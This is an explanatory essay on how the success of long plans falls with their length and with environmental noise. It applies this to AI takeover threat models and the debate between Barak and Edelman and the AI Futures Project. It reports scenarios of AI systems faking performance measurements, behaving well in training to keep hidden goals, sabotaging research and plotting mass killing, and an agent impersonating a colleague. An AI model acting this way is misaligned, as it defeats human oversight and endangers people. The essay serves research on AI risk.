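# How the success of long plans falls with their length and with a noisy environment

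## What a long plan is and how its chances are calculated

A long plan is a course of action that reaches its goal only after many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Space launches, military campaigns, coups and new railway lines all require long plans. Long plans tend to succeed less often than short ones, because each extra step can fail and each extra month gives conditions more time to change in ways the planner did not foresee. Reliability engineers, military historians and researchers who study large projects have gathered evidence on how much less often long plans succeed. Tests of AI agents (language models that software runs in a loop, so that they can use tools and act on the results) have recently added a good deal more evidence.

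How steeply success falls with a plan's length matters for catastrophic risk from AI. In many accounts of how an AI system, or a person using one, could kill very large numbers of people or seize control of a state, the plan has a long sequence of steps, such as acquiring resources, staying hidden, building something and using it. If success falls steeply with length, most such plans will fail, and the risk is smaller than the size of the final harm suggests. There is much less reason for reassurance if the decline is gentle, if better agents can flatten it, or if the harm can occur without the whole plan going well.

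An account of this kind, which names the actor, the steps and the conditions under which the harm comes about, is a threat model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds one from the number of actors who might try, the number of attempts each makes in a given period, the chance that the sequence of events succeeds, and the damage if it does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same factors in the formula Risk = N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt completes every step, and H is the expected harm from one that does. The length of the plan mainly affects P. Some threat models require a high P and others do not, but sorting them requires looking at the evidence first.

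### Steps, noise and feedback

The horizon of a plan is how far it reaches, in dependent steps or in time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, measures it as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions that a task requires, regardless of who attempts it. A "50% time horizon", by contrast, describes an AI system. It is the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

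*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run ends up taking, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. It describes an agent that had to ask a colleague where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and these two actions caused the damage.

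Environmental noise means changes and surprises outside the planner's control, such as failing tools, missing information, chance events and other people's reactions. How much it harms a plan depends on whether the planner can respond. In a fixed plan, which engineers call open-loop control, the steps are set in advance and carried out without adjustment. In feedback, or closed-loop, control, the planner observes the result of each step and adjusts the next one. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot. If a door has shut or someone has moved a cup since the plan was made, a robot following a fixed plan cannot adjust.

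Feedback allows recovery and retries. Recovery means noticing and repairing an error before it ends the attempt. A retry is a new attempt after a failed one, either at a single step or at the whole plan.

### The product rule

If a plan has n steps that must all succeed, each with the same chance p, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others, then the whole plan succeeds with chance p^n. This is because the first two steps both succeed with chance p × p, the first three with chance p × p × p, and each further step multiplies the chance by p again.

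Engineers have used this rule for machines since the Second World War. According to the US Department of Defense's reliability handbook, the German V-1 missile team developed what was probably the first reliability model, using an idea from Erich Pieruschka. The general version, which allows each part its own reliability, is often called Lusser's law. The handbook *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the same rule for multiplying the reliabilities of independent components in any system where all of them must work.

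| Per-step success | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A plan of twenty steps, each of which works 95% of the time, fails nearly two times in three. The length at which a plan's chance of success drops to one half is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step failure rate. That is 69 steps at a 1% failure rate and about 690 at 0.1%, so an agent that errs a tenth as often can complete a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

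The same calculation can include noise. Suppose that before each step there is a 2% chance of a change in the world that makes the rest of a fixed plan useless. At 99% per-step success, a 20-step plan now succeeds 55% of the time instead of 82%, and a 100-step plan 5% of the time instead of 37%. A planner with feedback might lose only the time it takes to find another route.

This calculation assumes that steps are independent, that the risk stays constant, that nobody can repair an error, that there is only one attempt, and that each step either works completely or fails completely. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied a multiplicative model to US federal programmes, and their figures made it seem paradoxical that any programme succeeded. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the supposed proof depended on its assumptions, that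 the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case. Some federal programmes do get carried out, and when the product is near zero for something that happens regularly, the inputs are probably wrong.

### When the risk is not constant

A survival curve shows the chance that an attempt has not yet failed after a given number of steps or minutes. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. If h1 is the hazard at the first step, h2 at the second and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − h1)(1 − h2)…(1 − hn). If the hazard is the same at every step, this is p^n again, where p is one minus the hazard.

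Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses a working week to explain a constant hazard. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, because success on Monday doesn't improve its chance on Tuesday. Doubling the length of the work therefore squares the chance of success. Radioactive atoms behave this way, but Ord remarks that it would be a surprising property in an agent that reasons.

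Most manufactured products do not behave this way over their whole lives. NIST describes the "bathtub" curve that engineers have repeatedly found, in which the failure rate starts high, falls quickly, stays flat for a long time, and then rises as parts wear out. A plan's failure rate could plausibly fall or rise over time. The plan may be riskiest at the start, if the planner has misunderstood the situation, or late, if small mistakes have piled up.

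The hazard rate includes only failures that end the attempt. In their study of agent runs, Wang and colleagues distinguish an error (something has gone wrong in the state of the work) from a failure (the work no longer meets its specification). An agent that mistypes a command, reads the error message and retypes it correctly has made an error, but its attempt has not failed.

### Second chances

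Suppose the planner can tell at once that a step has failed and may try it one more time. The step then fails only if both tries fail. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For two tries at 95% each, this is 99.75%. A plan of twenty such steps succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 36% without second tries.

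The gain from retrying depends heavily on noticing the failure. Wang and colleagues, the robotics group, extend the formula to a checker that sometimes misjudges a step. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, the 95% in the example drops to 60%, because the checker misses some failures and rejects some good work. Even unlimited tries raise it only to 89%. If the checker is right less than about 83% of the time, a plan with a single retry is less likely to succeed than one with no checking.

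*Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that cost, delay and rate limits also cap the number of retries, and that a retry budget shared across a whole chain leaves fewer retries per step as the chain gets longer. For example, if a planner detects failures perfectly, has three spare tries to use on any steps that fail, and has a 95% chance of success on each try, a 20-step plan succeeds 97% of the time and a 100-step plan 24%.

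The same formula applies to whole plans. Five independent attempts at the plan with a 36% chance produce at least one success about 89% of the time. A plan with a 1% chance, attempted a hundred times, succeeds at least once with probability 63%, which is why the risk formula includes N as well as P. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that a failure doesn't prevent further attempts. If all five attempts rest on the same false belief, the fifth will fail for the same reason as the first, and plotters arrested after one failure get no second attempt.

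Some evidence suggests that attempts by AI agents are far from independent in this sense. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that times AI agents on tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This is probably because some tasks are well within a given model's reach and others well beyond it, rather than because one run affects the next. Either way, a model that has failed a task once is less likely to succeed on a retry than its overall success rate would suggest.

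Recovery works differently because the attempt continues after an error. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, in a model where a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of finding and fixing the error, about six in ten survive, even though clean runs pick up errors just as often. Real recovery rates may not be constant either. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that agents that failed a check recovered within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on smaller workloads, but 73.0% of the time on workloads about sixteen times larger.

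### When steps depend on one another

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that multiplying the per-step chances of success gives a plan's exact chance of success, even if the steps depend on one another. For this to hold, each figure must be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Multiplying success rates measured separately for each step can give the wrong answer.

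Imagine an agent that makes no errors on half its days and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. It averages 95%, so the simple rule gives a 36% chance of completing twenty steps in one day. The true chance is 56%, because every plan succeeds on the error-free days. Dependence between steps can also make the true chance lower than the rule's figure, when an early mistake spoils the later steps that rely on it.

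*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the point directly, with workflows in which AI agents make long series of dependent calls to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when given them one at a time. If the segments were independent, it would complete about 35% of twenty-segment chains at that rate, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain can succeed without passing every intermediate check applied to the separate segments. The rest may be real competence. *Grounded Scaling* argues that even with positive dependence, the chance of success tends to zero as chains grow, unless some share of sessions carries no risk of error.

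The simple rule also leaves out that an actor may have several ways past the same obstacle, which matters for threat models in particular. Three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, give an 87.5% chance of getting past the obstacle, so a calculation that includes only one route will underestimate the actor's chances (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

Success also comes in degrees. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of an attacker's reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. This step arguably cannot fail, but it can turn up good or poor information, and the quality of that information changes the odds of every later step. A model that records only success or failure leaves out this effect.

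### Length and difficulty

Longer tasks are usually also harder. Compared with a one-day programming job, a two-day job tends to involve a larger system, vaguer requirements and decisions whose effects show up late. If an agent does well on ten-minute tasks and badly on ten-hour ones, it may be because there are more steps or because each step is harder.

The mixture can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ord notes that some tasks are probably easier than others per minute of work, and that averaging over them makes the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks in a collection carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 20%. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving attempts is about 3%, although no task has become safer.

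Zhao shows mathematically that researchers often cannot tell which of these is happening from the usual curve of success against task length. Tasks with a constant hazard and tasks whose hazard rises as the work goes on can produce the same curve, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task narrow the possibilities under certain assumptions, but separating the effect of length from that of difficulty requires experiments that give an agent the same task at several lengths.

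## The view that a noisy world defeats long plans

A long plan can fail because of unforeseeable events even if the planner makes no mistakes. Some researchers conclude that this unpredictability protects people against an AI system that plots over months or years. If chance and other people's reactions mostly determine the outcome of a ten-year plan, a far more intelligent planner would fail nearly as often as anyone else.

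The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in the essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argued that an AI would not win by playing "3-dimensional chess", their name for strategies too intricate for people to follow. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also accepted that someone would build an AI able to pursue strategies over years, but they doubted that it would overpower everybody else.

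### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the finished work on its own merits. Examples include winning a chess game, writing software to a specification and designing a bridge. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. By contrast, nobody can be confident that a ten-year company strategy is good until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman reserve "long-term" for goals that need planning on the scale of a takeover, over long periods and among many people. Such a plan might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

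They argue that an AI takeover requires two hypotheses to be true. Hypothesis 1 is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. Hypothesis 2 is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. Hypothesis 1 isn't enough, because by the time such an AI exists, its opponents will also have powerful AI programmers, security testers and analysts, all doing work that people can check. The contest that matters is therefore between a long-term AI and people with short-term AI, rather than between AI and people as they are today.

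Barak and Edelman compare two ways of running a company. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from an AI, which has to explain each proposal by its effect on something people can measure. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy with no short explanation, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of what happens in an enormous tree of possible continuations. The owners would have to trust it blindly for years. Such trust is justified in chess, where the rules never change, but Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that it would be justified in business.

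But the human in the first company may end up deciding very little. The authors also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, where one commenter argued that if the AI's analysis effectively settled the strategy, the human would be superfluous. The company would then have assembled a long-term planner out of short-term parts. The authors, though, argued only that an AI chief executive would not dominate human rivals as a chess program does, not that it would be worse than a human one.

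### Why intelligence might help less over longer horizons

The essay's first claim is that returns to information processing diminish as the horizon grows. Its example is weather forecasting, in which a complex simulation easily beats a simple rule a few days ahead but loses its advantage further out. According to the essay, the same is likely true of economies and other systems with many interacting people. Forecast errors grow with the horizon until they match those of a rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence does not improve the forecast. A strategy that relies on a long chain of moves and countermoves needs such long-range forecasts.

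For evidence from human careers, Barak and Edelman turned to figures that Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests. These are some of the scores for men in elite occupations:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
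| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors outscore the heads of the largest companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They also think it implausible that companies that pay chief executives so much could do better simply by hiring smarter ones.

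This is weak evidence. "Are CEOs Born Leaders?", a study of the same Swedish data, found that chief executives' cognitive ability rises with their company's assets and their own pay, although the effect is not very large. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay pointed to the study.

Selection on other qualities could also produce the pattern in the table. Suppose that among a million men, one in a thousand has a top score and one in a hundred has the temperament, experience and connections to run a large company. If the two are independent, only ten men have both, so most large companies must hire someone with a lower score even if intelligence helps at every level. Edelman conceded in the LessWrong discussion that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that even if a cleverer executive would do better, short-term AI tools might provide the same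 benefit.

The scores also cover only the human range. Another commenter estimated that the head of Amazon could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, all condensed by other people, whereas an AI could read some 30 million times as much of the company's data directly. It would probably find patterns in customers' behaviour that no summary contains. Test scores cannot show whether it would also choose a better ten-year strategy.

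Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, objected to the appeal to chaos. A chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds eventually loses information about its starting point, but wealth and technology have grown for a very long time without settling down. She argued that this growth leaves room for an AI to plan further ahead than people. Barak replied that one can separate a predictable trend, which a fairly simple rule captures best, from a chaotic part that amounts to noise over the long run. If he is right, intricate strategies gain little, but an AI might still be much better than people at following a simple rule such as "acquire resources and better technology."

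### Learning from rewards that come late

Claim 4 concerns training by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. If the only reward comes after H steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that reach the reward shrinks exponentially with H, by the same product rule that applies to plans. With a 5% risk of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 28,500 gets through 200 steps. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company that has made a bad acquisition cannot go back and choose again.

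Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives (Claim 5). They argued that such training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal were connected to the short-term objective (Claim 6). They added that people may be able to extract useful short-term modules from a long-term AI (Claim 2), and that limits on computing power and data may prevent an AI from improving itself indefinitely (Claim 3).

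One premise of this argument, written in 2022, was that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That premise is out of date. AI companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, write code and act as agents, and the software tasks that agents can complete have lengthened from minutes to a working day or more.

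The exponential in Claim 4 still applies, but its effect depends heavily on how skilled the system is when training begins. A language model has already learned a great deal from text. If that cuts the risk of a dead end from 5% to 0.5% per step, 37% of attempts get through 200 steps, which leaves plenty of successes to learn from. Developers can also reward intermediate results. One of the essay's authors expected something similar in 2022, when a commenter asked whether the essay implied that the AIs of 2026 would be unable to work autonomously for long periods. The author replied that they would work in pieces that each made visible progress, as a self-driving car would cross the United States one stretch at a time.

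Progress on long software tasks does not refute Claim 1. In the essay, writing software to a specification counts as short-term work, however many hours it takes, and the authors expected AI to become very good at it. Strategy over years remains largely untested, because evaluators mostly test agents on tasks that would take a person hours or days, and a ten-year strategy takes ten years to test fully.

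### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. A very capable AI would not automatically have power. Organisations would first make it prove itself where little was at stake. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. On this account, an AI's long plan depends at many points on people's permission, which the AI cannot obtain just by thinking harder.

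Narayanan and Kapoor also regard chess as a misleading guide to what AI can do elsewhere. Machines beat people at chess because they calculate faster, and few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. Much of the error in forecasting elections and other political events is irreducible because chance plays a large part, and they think trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams using simple software at such forecasts, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They expect agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long horizon in the open world to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

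*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. An observer in 1980 would probably have put it at the level of professional pundits. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting platform Metaculus has done better still by combining many people's judgements. The reply concedes that forecasting may not have much room left to improve. On power, it argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that AI companies, governments and armed forces may give it important work long before cautious institutions such as hospitals do.

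Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the limit on forecasting moves with better data and training, and that people can use AI to improve their own forecasts. They also restated their main argument that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should remain, external to the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

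They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", which affects how reassuring it is, because external limits stop a long plan only while people maintain them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to expect chief executives to defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. Executives who did that would be a weaker check on AI. *AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, where a failure of control could be especially dangerous.

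### Advantages that need no better foresight

An AI that can see no further ahead than well-equipped people might still win in other ways. A reader of Barak and Edelman commented that an AI needs only one workable strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every intricate strategy fails. But the AI would also have to recognise the workable one in advance, which is hard in an unpredictable world, and failed attempts could expose the AI. The comment does identify a problem with reasoning from averages. A planner that can choose will prefer plans that are short or can survive mistakes, so its plans should fail less often than long plans do in general.

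Another LessWrong commenter argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would avoid complex long-term plans. It could instead use superior engineering skills to break into computer networks and spread copies of itself, and would then be very hard to stop. Speed and numbers would help it, since thousands of copies could work at once on tasks that each take minutes. A third commenter suggested that the AI could accumulate money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal, and wait for an opportunity.

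The authors replied that people with short-term AI could do all of this too. Defenders can use AI to find and fix the security flaws an attacker is looking for. An AI that plans no better than people would then be one of many power-seeking actors, and deterrence, security and coordination could restrain it as they restrain the others. This requires the defenders' AI to be roughly as capable as the attacker's and to stay on their side.

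Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned whether AI trained on short tasks would stay on people's side. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code by measuring how well the code performs in use. The AI may learn to fake the measurements. If the company later discovers this and trains the AI to stop, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to fake only what nobody will ever discover. In the second case, training on short tasks has produced a long-term goal. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that this kind of tampering becomes a significant problem under current training methods. He put the chance of serious trouble from another route at about 25%. In that route, an AI that already has a long-term goal behaves well during training so that the training leaves the goal intact. Neither route requires the AI to be better than people at long-term planning.

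Edelman replied that Hypothesis 2 would be true only if such deception arose extremely consistently, because otherwise people could still rely on powerful systems without hidden goals. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but said people might be unable to tell which systems were deceiving them.

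## The view that better agents outgrow the problem

Barak and Edelman think long plans are difficult mainly because of the nature of the world, and that no planner can get around this by thinking harder. Other researchers, most of whom expect advanced AI to be very dangerous, mainly blame the weaknesses of present agents. They argue that an agent could carry out extremely long plans if it made fewer mistakes, noticed the ones it did make and changed course when something unexpected happened. AI companies are working on all of these skills.

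### Small gains in accuracy

The simplest argument for this view uses the product rule itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the rule to show how long a plan can be before its chance of success falls to a chosen level, s. If each step succeeds with chance p, that length is the H for which p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

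| Per-step success (p) | Steps at s = 50% | Steps at s = 80% | Steps at s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 220 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 | 2,200 | 100 |

On a test of a hundred separate steps, an agent at 99.9% would get only about one more step right than an agent at 99%, even though its horizon is ten times as long. Doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate, so two doublings raise p from 99% to 99.5% and then to about 99.75%. Each doubling therefore adds less to the test score than the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

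The right-hand column is less favourable to the planner. An agent that succeeds at each step 99.99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 6,900 steps, but if it can accept only a 1% risk of failure, it is limited to about 100 steps. A plotter who expects only one chance is closer to the second case.

The formula makes the same assumptions as the product rule. Sinha and colleagues adopted them only for illustration, and their own experiments contradicted the assumption of constant accuracy. The formula also treats failures from outside the agent the same way as the agent's own mistakes. Suppose again that before each step there is a 2% chance that the world changes in a way that ruins a fixed plan. Raising the agent's own accuracy from 99% to 99.99% then lengthens the 50% horizon from 23 steps to only 34. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't answer Barak and Edelman, because the agent also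 needs some way to respond to surprises.

### Changing the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (summarized by AI Frontiers, 2025) that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the book's online supplement, describes an experiment that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then takes it in. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight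 in.

The first wasp acted as if she were following a script, and the second as if she had learned that the script was failing. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same contrast between a driver who has memorised a list of turns and one who knows the map and can get round a closed road. They argue that evolution kept producing more flexible animals because flexible strategies work against more kinds of obstacles. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement, they suggest that curing ageing would require an AI with the same persistence, and that companies will build such AIs because they want hard problems solved.

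Soares had already applied the argument to long tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He wrote that the world keeps "throwing wrenches" into plans, so an AI that reliably reaches distant targets will probably remove or work around obstacles and then turn back towards its target. He called this "wanting" the target, using the word only to describe behaviour. Such an AI would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle, and Soares thought its target was unlikely to be exactly the one its makers intended.

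Soares's point is that an AI that succeeds at long tasks in a surprising world must be good at recovering from surprises. The point is nearly a tautology, as he said, and doesn't show that anyone will build an AI that succeeds at plans lasting years. A reviewer of the essay also noted that an AI could pursue a long-term goal but want even more to act with integrity, which would make its skill at getting past obstacles much less dangerous.

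A little experimental evidence supports the idea that adaptability matters. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes a simple test of adaptability based on developmental psychology. Agents' results on the test have a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-bench scores.

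Replanning can greatly extend an agent's horizon. If the agent in the example finds another route nine times out of ten when the world changes, the risk from outside falls from 2% to 0.2% per step. At 99.99% accuracy, its 50% horizon is then about 330 steps instead of 34. This works only if another route exists and the agent discovers in time that the first one has closed. It also matters whether the obstacle is an accident or an opponent, because a door that has blown shut does nothing further, but a security team that has found one intrusion will start looking for the next.

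Replanning also weakens the argument from chaos, because an agent that keeps adjusting its plan has less need for a ten-year forecast. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, with perhaps a vague idea of where it might lead. Barak and Edelman could accept this, but would probably add that people can do each stage with the help of short-term AI, so an AI working alone would gain no decisive advantage.

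### Checking and repairing the work

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that reliably noticing and correcting mistakes was perhaps one of the biggest things agents lacked for long tasks. A blog post by his colleagues gives an example from when the best models could manage tasks of up to about an hour. Anthropic's Claude, playing the video game Pokémon, spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often apparently forgetting where it was or repeating what it had already done. A player who noticed the repetition could have stopped it.

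In many fields, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman use this fact to argue that people could verify the work of a smarter AI, but an AI can also check its own work. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and then finds and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Its failure rate falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes a 100-step plan 90% of the time instead of 37%.

If ten of the hundred steps have results that come too late to check, the chance of success drops to 83%, and those ten steps carry more risk than the other ninety together. In software, a programmer can often test a step within seconds. A plotter may not learn for months whether an accomplice has talked, and may never learn whether a failed strategy was bad or unlucky. If agents improve mainly at steps they can check, the remaining steps will account for a growing share of failures.

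Slow results also make these skills harder to learn. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an AI in a data centre cannot practise founding a company or fighting a war a billion times a day. The project hopes that general skills learned on shorter tasks will carry over, which is plausible, since people rarely get to practise such things either.

### Many copies and many attempts

Software is easy to copy. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes a "superhuman coder" that would be as useful to an AI company as thirty copies of every human engineer, each working at thirty times human speed. Such a workforce could try many approaches at once and keep the best. If one attempt at a problem succeeds half the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time.

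However, copies of the same model may not be independent. If half of those failures come from a blind spot that all the copies share, every copy fails on a quarter of the problems, and no number of copies can raise the success rate above 75%. Adding copies as checkers doesn't remove the blind spot either. In a test of a related idea, Sinha and colleagues found that combining several outputs from a small model did not match the gains from using a larger one.

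A faster agent faces less of the noise that builds up over time. A plan that consists entirely of thinking and coding might take a month instead of thirty, which leaves much less time for conditions to change. But factories, elections and laboratory cultures don't become thirty times faster when the planner does. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027 but waits until 2030 to kill nearly everyone, because it first uses robots to build an industrial base that can run without people.

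In the same scenario, the AI also avoids taking many risks. It stays inside the company that made it and sabotages research so that its successor will share its goals, while managers and then governments hand it more and more decisions. Lifland told AXRP that the AI doesn't simply escape because the leading companies control most of the necessary chips, and because the more copies an escaped AI spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally others against it. The argument from many attempts therefore applies best where failures do little to set back the plan or go unnoticed. It fits a secret plan against alert opponents poorly, and in that case the AI in Lifland's scenario relies on patience and people's trust instead.

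### A horizon without limit

The AI Futures Project observes that a good human programmer can write both short and long programs, and that people seem to have no fixed time horizon of the kind AI agents have. People handle a large project by dividing it into parts, attempting one, and then moving on, trying again or rethinking the plan. An agent that has mastered this loop could apply it to a project of any length, so extending its horizon from a year to a hundred thousand years should require fewer new skills than extending it from a second to a day. Lifland therefore expects each doubling of the horizon to need less additional computing power and research than the one before. He also expects the 50% time horizon to become infinite once an AI is better than the best people at tasks of every length.

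A plan of unlimited length can have an even chance of success only if the hazard rate falls quickly as the plan goes on. If the risk of failure is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, the chance of completing n steps is 1/(n + 1), which still shrinks towards zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never drops below one half. In a world that keeps producing new surprises, the agent would have to recover from nearly all of them to make the hazard rate fall this fast.

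A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any finite system has a finite horizon. The commenter noted that chess programs are far better than people at chess but cannot solve infinitely long puzzles. The commenter also estimated that a software engineer does about ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. This is a good objection to the forecast's mathematics, but it gives little reason to worry less about the risk, since ten years is long enough for most of the plans that concern people.

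The forecasts have moved a good deal, in both directions. They extrapolate METR's measurements of how quickly agents' time horizons have grown, mostly on software tasks. Critics found errors in the first version, and the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting them moved one median date for superhuman coding from August 2027 to November 2029. The project's more thorough *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original. Three months after that, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newly tested models had done well. A forecaster at METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that predictions from January already looked much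 too conservative a month later.

So the trend could speed up or slow down. Lifland expects it to slow within a few years if AI has not automated much of the research by then, because spending on chips and the number of researchers hired cannot keep growing at their present rates. He also doubts that results on METR's tasks translate directly into real work, and once said an AI might need a horizon of 1,200 years on those tasks to handle real projects lasting a few months.

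### Where the predictions differ

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an AI's advantage over people shrinks or grows with the length of the task. Barak and Edelman expect it to shrink, because extra intelligence adds little to distant forecasts. Lifland expects it to eventually grow for sufficiently capable AI, because a long task gives more opportunities to use superior skill at planning and correcting errors. If he is right, the curve of success against task length should become flatter as agents improve. He told AXRP that this flattening did not seem to have happened yet.

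The two views also differ about noise. If replanning and repair are as powerful as Soares and the AI Futures Project believe, stronger agents should lose less of their success than weaker ones when tools fail, information is missing or other people react. If Barak and Edelman are right, the gap between strong and weak planners should narrow as conditions become less predictable. The two sides disagree similarly about running companies. In *AI 2027*, the company's managers let AI make nearly all strategic decisions within months because it is so obviously better at them, whereas Barak and Edelman expect a human chief executive with AI advisers to keep up.

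## The view that serious harm needs no successful plan

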